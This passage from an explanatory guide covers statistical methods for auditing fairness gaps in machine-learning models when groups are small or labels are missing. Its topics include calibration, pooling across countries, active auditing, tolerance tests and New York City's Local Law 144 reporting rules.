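Poor predictions can also make the estimate worse. Kawano and colleagues estimated a language model's accuracy on 34 types of task from a tenth of the questions, about 27 per type. Using only those questions, the typical error was 8.2 points. Adding a weaker model's answers as the prediction raised the error to 10.6 points, while using the share of earlier models that had answered each question correctly lowered it from 8.2 to 7.4. Multiplying the prediction by a factor estimated from the data solves this problem, because the factor shrinks when the prediction is poor. With this factor, the error using the weaker model's answers was 8.0 points.

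### Using trusted labels to check a range

Elzayn, Black and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features*, use trusted labels to justify a range for the gap. The range runs between the weighted estimate and the slope of a regression of the model's decision on the probability. In the example with names, the two kinds of name differ by 8 points in selection rate and by 0.8 in probability, so the slope is 8 ÷ 0.8 = 10 points. The weighted estimate is 6.4 points. Ghazimatin and colleagues' alternative corrections gave the same two values earlier, when the auditor had no way to choose between them.

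The true gap lies between the two estimates if two patterns point in the same direction:

- Among people with the same probability, the model selects men more often than women.
- Among people of the same gender, the model selects those with more typically male names more often.

Both patterns can also be reversed. The auditor checks them in the trusted set. In the example, the second pattern is absent because the model treats people of the same gender alike regardless of their names, so the true gap of 10 points is exactly at one end of the range.

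The range between the two estimates can miss the true gap when the patterns conflict, as they did for the lender that favoured group b. That lender approved members of group a less often than their neighbours, but within each group it approved people from group a's neighbourhood more often. The true gap was 10 points, but the weighted estimate was 18.4 and the regression estimate was 115, which is impossible. A large enough trusted set would reveal the conflict.

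Elzayn and colleagues tested the method on race, using models that predicted voter turnout in six US states. Only 1,500 of the 150,000 voters in each test had a true race label. The method's ranges always contained the true gap after allowing for sampling error, and they were on average 3.8 times narrower than those from an earlier method. However, the earlier method is easy to beat, because its ranges ran from about −0.5 to 0.5. Using the 1,500 true labels alone would be a tougher comparison. If a quarter of the voters were Black, those labels would give a selection rate gap with a margin of error of at most 6 points.

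### When the outcome is missing

Sometimes the auditor knows everyone's gender but not the true outcomes. For instance, a platform may have a score for every job candidate but need an expert to review each profile to determine who is qualified. Ji and colleagues developed a Bayesian calibration method for this situation. It cannot fill in missing genders because it requires each person's group as input.

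The method starts from the few people whose outcomes are known. For each gender, it fits a curve that turns the model's score s into a probability of being truly positive:

f(s) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−c − a log s + b log(1 − s)))

If a and b are 1 and c is 0, the curve leaves the score unchanged. Other values correct scores that are too high, too low or too extreme. The method then applies the curve to everyone whose outcome is unknown and adds up the probabilities. Suppose this group includes 1,000 women, and the model marks 300 of them positive. If the calibrated probabilities for those 300 average 0.7, the method estimates that 210 of them are truly positive. If the probabilities for the other 700 average 0.1, it estimates that the model missed 70 truly positive women, which gives a TPR of 210 ÷ 280 = 75%. The method repeats the calculation for 800 plausible sets of curves to get an interval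 as well as an estimate.

The table shows the average error, in percentage points, of the estimated gender gap for a small neural network on four prediction tasks. Ji and colleagues drew the known outcomes at random 100 times.

| Dataset | Accuracy gap, 10 outcomes only | With calibration | TPR gap, 200 outcomes only | With calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 19.7 | 5.1 | 16.3 | 4.3 |
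| COMPAS (reoffending) | 33.7 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 1.9 |
| COMPAS (violent reoffending) | 20.6 | 5.4 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| German Credit | 30.7 | 8.2 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

Calibration reduced the error by roughly 70% to 85% in every case except the German Credit TPR gap, where it made the estimate worse. That test set has only 334 people, and the researchers treated the gap among all of them as the true gap. With 200 outcomes known, the simple estimate already used most of the people included in the true gap.

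The improvement depends on how well the curve fits. In the example above, if the true average among the 700 rejected women were 0.15 instead of 0.1, their TPR would be 67%, not 75%. For naive Bayes, another type of model, calibration reduced the error of the TPR gap on Adult only from 15.0 to 11.5 points. Ji and colleagues also found that the method's intervals became too narrow as the number of known outcomes grew, probably because the curve could not match the true relationship exactly. The people with known outcomes must also be a random sample. For example, a lender that observes repayment only for approved applicants cannot check the curve at the scores of applicants it rejects.

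*Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) develops a related method that also uses other recorded information about each person to recalibrate the predictions. It allows the share of known outcomes to be vanishingly small, as in many biomedical datasets, whereas the theory behind prediction-powered inference usually assumes that this share stays fixed as the dataset grows.

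### Pooling across countries

If a country is still too small after these steps, the auditor can use data from other countries to improve its estimate. Ekstrand and Kluver did something similar for readers. Someone who has rated two books by women out of five has the same proportion as someone who has rated 20 out of 50, but the second proportion is much stronger evidence of the reader's habits. In their hierarchical model, each reader has an underlying tendency to read women, and these tendencies follow a common distribution. The model moves each reader's estimate toward the average, and does so most for readers with few books. The adjustment was small overall because readers really do differ. Among Amazon users, the standard deviation was 0.32 for the observed proportions and 0.29 for the model's estimates.

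For gender gaps in many countries, a standard version is the Fay–Herriot model. Let z be the gap measured in one country, d its sampling variance, m the average gap across countries and σ² the variance of the true gaps between countries. The pooled estimate is:

γz + (1 − γ)m, with γ = σ² ÷ (σ² + d)

The auditor can estimate σ² by subtracting the average sampling variance from the variance of the measured gaps, as in the previous section. Suppose the average gap is 3 points, the true gaps have a standard deviation of 4 points, and three countries of different sizes each have a measured gap of 15 points:

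| Truly positive people | Standard error before pooling | Weight on the country's own data (γ) | Pooled gap | Typical error after pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 women, 28 men | 14.6 points | 0.07 | 3.8 points | 3.9 points |
| 100 of each | 5.9 points | 0.32 | 6.8 points | 3.3 points |
| 1,090 of each | 1.8 points | 0.83 | 13.0 points | 1.6 points |

In the smallest country, a measured gap of 15 points is probably mostly noise, so the model gives it little weight, which reduces the typical error by almost three quarters. The pooled gap for this country mainly reflects the gaps measured in the other countries.

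This becomes a problem if the country is unusual. Suppose its true gap is 25 points, perhaps because the model handles its language badly. The pooled estimate would average 4.5 points, with a 95% interval from about −3 to 12. An auditor who looked only at the pooled figure would conclude that the country is much like the rest. The typical error of 3.9 points is an average over countries whose gaps follow the assumed distribution, so it does not apply to an outlier. Pooling therefore helps estimate gaps across many countries, but it is a poor way to find a single country where the model performs unusually badly.

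*Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026), a study of school assessments, found a similar problem in simulations. For very small groups, strong pooling improved interval coverage but increased error when the borrowed data came from a population unlike the group.

Kawano and colleagues compared pooled and direct estimates of the language model's accuracy on the 34 types of task. Pooling toward a single average barely improved on the direct estimates, probably because accuracy varies widely between tasks, so σ² is large and pooling hardly moves the estimates. Pooling worked better when the target for each task depended on how earlier models had done on it, and when the estimates also drew on information from related tasks. With a good predictor, these two changes reduced the typical error from 8.2 to 6.5 points. Pooling prediction-corrected estimates instead of direct ones reduced it further,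 to 5.9. A team auditing by country could similarly pull each country's estimate toward those of countries with the same language or the same version of the product.

On the PRISM ratings, the best pooled model narrowed the intervals from 15 to 7 points on a 100-point scale for the quarter of groups with the least precise direct estimates. Those groups also had the lowest satisfaction. Interval coverage stayed close to 95% on average across all groups, but it could be lower for the most unusual group.

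Kawano and colleagues compared models without knowing the true values by splitting the labelled sample into five parts, fitting each model on four, and checking its estimates against direct estimates from the fifth. Because the direct estimates are noisy, they subtracted the error this noise adds. In one PRISM sample, the corrected scores ranked seven candidate methods correctly. Without the correction, the chosen method's estimated error was several times its true error.

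### Choosing which cases to send to the model

An outside auditor may have data on many people whose gender and outcomes are known, but have to pay for every answer from the model. Active auditing uses the answers so far to choose which cases to send next. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, train two small language models to imitate the audited model. Both must roughly match the answers it has already given, but one is trained to make the fairness gap as large as possible and the other to make it as small as possible. The auditor then queries the cases on which the two disagree most. As answers accumulate, the two imitations can differ less, so the range between their gaps narrows.

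They tested the method on a toxic comment detector that they had deliberately made unfair, and on GPT-4.1-mini, which guessed occupations from biographies of women and men. The fairness gap was the difference between groups in AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. The table shows how many queries were needed to bring the average error below a target.

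| | Error below 0.02 | Error below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Comments, active auditing | 144 | 80 |
| Comments, stratified sampling | 5,956 | 452 |
| Biographies, active auditing | 340 | 148 |
| Biographies, stratified sampling | 1,748 | 212 |

The results for biographies are less impressive than they look because the true gender gap was only about 0.02 to 0.045. An auditor who sent no queries and reported a gap of zero would be within 0.05 of the true value. Active auditing was also less accurate than ordinary sampling during the first 100 or so queries. Hartmann and colleagues also warn that the range is not a guaranteed interval when the imitations differ greatly in design from the audited model, and that retraining them repeatedly takes a lot of computing power.

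Choosing queries actively can, in theory, reduce the number an audit needs. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) compares how many queries it takes to estimate the largest gap between k groups to within ε. Sampling each group separately takes a number proportional to k ÷ ε², so halving the error requires four times as many queries. The paper's method sends the model data on one person from each group at a time and receives only the differences between the model's answers. For sufficiently simple types of model, the number of queries grows no faster than about 1 ÷ ε, so halving the error at most doubles the number. For more complex types, choosing queries actively may be no better than choosing them at random.

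Making more queries improves a fairness estimate more than gaining access to a model's internal workings. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained neural networks to estimate the demographic parity gap of small classifiers from 4 to 100 queries. For all but the smallest networks, increasing the number of queries reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. Also seeing the classifier's internal layers reduced it by only 1 to 3 points. This makes sense because the gap depends only on the classifier's answers. The figures are optimistic, since Goyal and colleagues kept whichever of 64 runs did best on the test data, and their networks learned from more than a thousand classifiers whose gaps were already known.

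Active auditing cannot make up for a shortage of people. Ajarra and Basu report an error of 0.00002 on the COMPAS dataset, but this measures how far their estimate is from the gap among the people in that dataset. Even with 3,000 people in each of two groups, that gap could easily differ from the gap in the wider population by more than a percentage point. In the country with 12 labelled women who are truly positive, the margin of error will still be about 29 points even if the auditor queries the model about all 12.

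The remedies reduce different errors, so a team may need more than one:

| Remedy | Error it reduces | What it requires | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed sample of gender labels | Statistical bias from missing labels, and sampling variance if it targets scarce cases | Known chances of selection and a high response rate | People who do not answer may differ from those who do |
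| Trusted labels combined with gender probabilities | Statistical bias of the proxy, and sampling variance of a small trusted set | Gender, probability, decision and any outcome for the same representative people | A small trusted set gives a noisy correction |
| Bayesian calibration | Sampling variance from having few known outcomes | Known gender, and outcomes for a random sample | A poorly fitting curve adds statistical bias |
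| Pooling across groups | Sampling variance in small groups | Groups that resemble each other, or good predictors of how they differ | A real gap in an unusual group may disappear |
| Active auditing | Error from having few model answers | A large pool of people with known gender and outcomes | The pool may be too small or unrepresentative |

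## Reporting the result and deciding what it justifies

To judge a fairness gap, a reader needs to know how many people it is based on, how many the auditor left out, and how many other gaps she examined. In one sample from the country with 12 labelled women, the model favoured women by 21 percentage points, but its true gap could easily favour men.

### A specimen report

The example below covers three of the 60 countries that an auditor compared. Country A is the one with 12 labelled women, and the figures for B and C are invented. Before looking at any gap, the auditor set a tolerance of five percentage points in either direction for the TPR gap. She left the unknown bucket out of the gap calculations and did not infer anyone's gender.

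| | Country A | Country B | Country C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender coverage, truly positive members | 2% | 90% | 95% |
| Same, among those found / missed by the model | 2.1% / 1.5% | 90.1% / 89.5% | 95.1% / 94.8% |
| Truly positive members in the unknown bucket | 1,960 | 889 | 947 |
| Women found | 12 of 12 | 2,100 of 3,000 | 6,200 of 8,000 |
| Men found | 22 of 28 | 4,000 of 5,000 | 8,000 of 10,000 |
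| TPR gap, men minus women (points) | −21.4 | 10.0 | 2.5 |
| 95% interval, corrected for 60 comparisons | −53 to 29 | 6.7 to 13.4 | 0.5 to 4.6 |
| Minimum detectable gap, same correction | 61 | 4.1 | 2.6 |
| Verdict | Unresolved | Above tolerance | Below tolerance |

The intervals use Newcombe's method with a Bonferroni correction, and the minimum detectable gaps assume TPRs of 75% for women and 80% for men. The report gives the counts, so a reader who prefers another method can redo the calculation.

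The intervals allow only for sampling variance, so the report also needs to address the missing labels. If gender coverage is equal for women and men, then by the earlier sensitivity formula the verdict on country B holds as long as labelled and unlabelled people of the same gender differ in TPR by less than about 8 points. For country C the limit is about 4 points, because its interval ends close to the tolerance.

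### Three verdicts

The verdicts follow from where the interval lies:

- **Above tolerance:** the whole interval lies beyond the tolerance, so the data show a gap too large to accept.
- **Below tolerance:** the whole interval lies within the tolerance, so any gap is small enough to accept.
- **Unresolved:** the interval crosses a tolerance limit, so the data fit both an acceptable gap and an unacceptable one.

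An unresolved result can still be informative. For example, an interval from 2 to 9 points shows that there is a gap, but not whether it exceeds 5 points.

Selvaraj and colleagues applied these rules in their audit of Anterior's insurance system, with a tolerance of five points. They concluded that differences by sex, age and socioeconomic status were below the tolerance, and left race unresolved. The unadjusted interval for race, from −4.8 to 3.7 points, fit within the tolerance. However, the intervals adjusted for the medical guideline and one other characteristic were 10.2 to 10.7 points wide, too wide to fit in the range from −5 to 5. The adjusted comparison therefore could not have shown that the difference by race was within the tolerance, whatever the estimate.

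Many reports use only two verdicts, "significant" and "not significant". In the specimen, this would flag country C, where the gap is small and well measured, and clear country A, where the gap could be very large. A result is "not significant" when the data are compatible with a gap of zero, and data on only 12 women are compatible with almost any gap.

This also rewards poor data. If country B had labels for only 60 of its truly positive women and 100 of its truly positive men, with the same TPRs, the ordinary 95% interval would run from about −4 to 24 points. The gap would no longer be significant, even though the model treated women exactly as before.

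### Testing against a tolerance

Every significance test starts from an assumption and keeps it unless the data contradict it. For a gap in men's favour and a tolerance of five points, an auditor can choose between three:

| Test | Starting assumption | What the data can show |
|---|---|---|
| Zero gap | There is no gap | There is some gap |
| Violation | The gap is at most five points | The gap is larger than five points |
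| Equivalence | The gap is at least five points | The gap is smaller than five points |

A small group rarely provides enough data to reject any of these assumptions, so the result depends largely on which test the auditor chooses. To show that the gap is acceptable, she needs the equivalence test or an interval that lies entirely within the tolerance, because failing to show a violation is not enough.

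Tang and colleagues' 2026 tests check for violations, and their certifying test also gives a lower bound on the gap. If the bound is above the tolerance, the auditor can report a violation. If it is between zero and the tolerance, there is a gap, but the test has not proven a violation.

The test covered 2,174 Black and white defendants whom COMPAS had labelled high risk. The label was correct more often for Black defendants, by at least 2.5 percentage points at the 90% confidence level. This counts as a violation if the tolerance is one point but not if it is three, so an auditor who picked the tolerance after seeing the bound could have reached either conclusion. The bound is probably too high, because the method treats the white defendants' rate as known exactly, even though it comes from the same limited data.

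Tang and colleagues' more sensitive screening tests are better suited to choosing which groups to examine next, so a screening alert is a reason to collect more labels. They simulated audits of 26 groups of about 38 people, all with gaps exactly at the tolerance, and applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The certifying test wrongly flagged at least one group in 5% of audits, and the most sensitive screening test did so in 90%. But when every group exceeded the tolerance by 0.2 standard deviations, the certifying test found only 12% of the violations, while the screening test found 46%.

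### Counting only the part of a gap beyond noise

Teams that compare many models often want one number instead of a list of verdicts. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), published in November, proposes a score called the significant excess. It is the distance from zero to the nearest end of the confidence interval:

- Positive gap: excess = the larger of 0 and the lower limit
- Negative gap: excess = the larger of 0 and −(upper limit)

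If the interval includes zero, the excess is zero. With the intervals in the specimen report, the excess is 0 points for country A, 6.7 for country B and 0.5 for country C. The average excess is 2.4 points, while the average size of the measured gaps is 11.3 points, mostly because of the noisy figure for country A. The paper itself compares each subgroup with everyone else and takes its intervals from the size-adaptive test described earlier, without correcting them for the number of subgroups.

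The obvious objection is that a small group can get a perfect score however badly the model treats it. The paper's own simulation shows how often this happens. It gave some groups a true TPR of 70%, compared with 85% for the reference group, and varied the number of truly positive cases:

| Truly positive cases in the group | 5 | 10 | 30 | 80 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of groups with a certified gap | 9% | 23% | 52% | 85% | 95% |

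In a related simulation, groups with no true gap were certified as having one about 7% of the time. With five cases, a gap was therefore hardly more likely to be reported when the true gap was 15 points than when there was none.

Averaging makes this worse. If the other 57 countries in the specimen audit were too small for any excess to be detected, the average excess would fall from 2.4 to 0.12 points, even though nothing had changed in country B. Small datasets also tend to look fair. On German Credit, with 500 people in the test set, an ordinary model had an average of 0.3 certified TPR gaps among 31 subgroups. On Adult, with about 40,700 test records, the model had 61 among 221 subgroups.

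*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* accepts the objection and recommends publishing the score with the measured gaps, their intervals, the group counts and the minimum detectable gaps. It also recommends treating any group without a certified gap as unresolved. For these groups, it suggests collecting more data, pooling, or adopting policies that do not depend on statistical significance. If someone suspects harm in a group too small to test, the paper recommends examining how the system makes its decisions.

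The same problem affects training. The paper's training method, SAFER, mainly penalises gaps that are large relative to the noise, so a real gap in a small group may go uncorrected. But penalising every measured gap may not help small groups much either, because the model can fit the noise. In groups with about six truly positive training cases, an ordinary penalty reduced the average gap by 9.0 points on the training data but only 3.7 on new data. At a similar level of overall performance, SAFER reduced it by 9.8 points on the training data and 7.1 on new data. These are averages over ten simulated runs, and the paper calls its evidence for SAFER's advantage directional.

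### New York City's 2% rule

Many auditors leave out groups below a minimum size. This keeps meaningless figures out of a report and can protect privacy, since a selection rate of 0% for a group of two reveals what happened to both people. But readers then can't see how the model treats the people left out. In one of their COMPAS analyses of women, Tang and colleagues omitted six combinations of race and age with fewer than eight people, including Hispanic women in all three age bands. They listed the omitted groups, so readers can at least see who is missing.

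New York City has written a minimum size into law. Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out what the audit must contain. For each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two, the employer must publish the number of applicants, the selection rate and the impact ratio. The impact ratio is the group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. (For tools that produce a score, the rate is the share of the group scoring above the median.)

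Under *The Rules of the City of New York*, an auditor may leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. The report must then justify the exclusion and give the category's number of applicants and its selection or scoring rate. A reader can therefore still calculate the missing ratio from the published rates.

In one of the city's worked examples, 17 of the 2,571 applicants were Native American women, and the tool selected seven of them. Their impact ratio is 0.789, the only one below 0.8 among the 14 combined categories. US federal guidelines generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact. If the tool had selected one more of these women, their ratio would have been 0.90. Because they make up 0.7% of the applicants, the rule allows an auditor to leave their ratio out. That would avoid a warning that depends on one decision, but it would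 also remove the lowest ratio in the table.

A percentage is a poor criterion for excluding groups because precision depends on the number of people. In an audit of a million applicants, a group of 19,000 falls below 2%, although its selection rate has a margin of error of less than one percentage point. The city's other example has 168 applicants, so a group of four makes up 2.4% and the auditor has to include it. Three of the four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men in that example scored above the median, so their rate of 75% tied with Hispanic men's for the highest. If the fourth had also scored above the median, every other group's rate would have been divided by 100% instead of 75%, and the ratio for white women would have dropped from 0.53 to 0.40. A minimum count, such as 30 people, would prevent this without excluding the group of 19,000.

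People in an unknown category are counted but left out of every rate. The first example has 250 applicants of unknown sex or race and a reported gap of one point between men and women. If all 250 were men or women whose sex was unknown, the true gap could range from about 8 points in women's favour to 10 points in men's. The rules do not require employers to report how many of the 250 the tool selected, or how many were missing only their race.

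The rules do not require an interval, a significance test or a minimum detectable gap either. They mention statistical significance only where they allow an employer to use test data if its own records are too few for a "statistically significant bias audit", a phrase they do not define. Significance describes the result of a test rather than a whole audit, and a large, precise audit of a fair tool might find no significant gap. A requirement to state the minimum detectable gap would be clearer.

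There is also no pass mark. According to JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, the city's guidance says that employers do not have to act on an audit's outcome. Enforcement has been weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews. Enforcement may be getting stricter. In November, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) told clients to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department in general.

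### Who has to prove what

Himmelreich and colleagues argue that the treatment of small groups is a moral question as well as a statistical one. They propose three conditions for a fairness metric:

- **Minimal justice:** the standard should not be lower for some groups than for others, least of all for groups that already face discrimination.
- **Consistent conceptualization:** the metric should apply one idea of fairness to everyone, without exceptions. They criticise a measure that tolerates severe discrimination as long as it affects few people.
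- **Incentive compatibility:** nobody should be able to improve the result by collecting less data or by making predictions they know to be wrong.

By these conditions, a minimum-size rule is hard to defend if it excludes a group from the verdict altogether. No fairness standard then applies to that group, and a company can keep it excluded by not collecting gender labels.

Their alternative is to ask whether the model works well enough for each group, an idea philosophers call sufficiency. This still leaves open where the burden of proof lies. Their "optimist" presumes that the model is good enough until the data show otherwise, while their "pessimist" presumes that it isn't until the data show that it is.

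Suppose a platform requires a TPR of at least 70% for every group, and one country has 12 truly positive women with a gender label. With an exact test at the 5% level, the auditor can show that the model falls short only if it identifies five or fewer of these women, and that it meets the standard only if it identifies all 12. For any result from six to 11, the optimist would pass the model because it hasn't been shown to fall short, and the pessimist would fail it because it hasn't been shown to meet the standard. If the true TPR is 75%, such a result occurs about 95% of the time.

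A company judged by the optimist's rule is safer with fewer labels, whereas one judged by the pessimist's rule has to collect enough to show that its model is fair. Himmelreich and colleagues acknowledge this weakness of the optimist's rule, but when they tested the rule on 18 datasets, its score tended to rise as they added data. That is only partly reassuring, because they also retrained the models on the larger samples, which may have improved the models. A company that adds labels only to its audit would not get that benefit.

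A model can meet a sufficiency standard despite a large gap between women and men. For example, a model with a TPR of 72% for women and 95% for men meets a 70% standard for both, even though the gap is 23 points. Most people would want to know about that gap in a tool that allocates jobs, because candidates compete with one another. A minimum standard therefore works better alongside the comparison between women and men than in place of it.

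Reporting a result as "unresolved" avoids presuming that the model is either fair or unfair, but someone still has to decide whether to deploy it. If an unresolved result has no consequences, it has the same effect as a pass. An organisation can prevent this by attaching an obligation to the verdict, such as a deadline for collecting more labels, or human review of rejected candidates until those labels are available. The obligation can be stricter where a mistake would do more harm.

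### Looking for a cause when the group is too small

For groups too small to test, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* suggests examining how the system reaches a decision, which inputs it relies on, how gender could influence the result, and what records show about actual practice, none of which requires a minimum number of women.

Suppose country A's language has masculine and feminine forms of most job titles, and the model matches each candidate's title against a dictionary containing mainly masculine forms. An engineer could discover this by reading the dictionary. The auditor could then take several thousand profiles, change only the gendered form of the job title, and count how often the model's decision changes. Because she compares two versions of the same profile, she does not need to know anyone's gender.

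If many decisions change, the team has good reason to correct the dictionary, even though the TPR gap in country A remains unresolved. The experiment does not measure that gap, which also depends on how many women use the feminine forms and on other differences between women's and men's profiles. If few decisions change, the auditor has ruled out only one possible cause of the gap.
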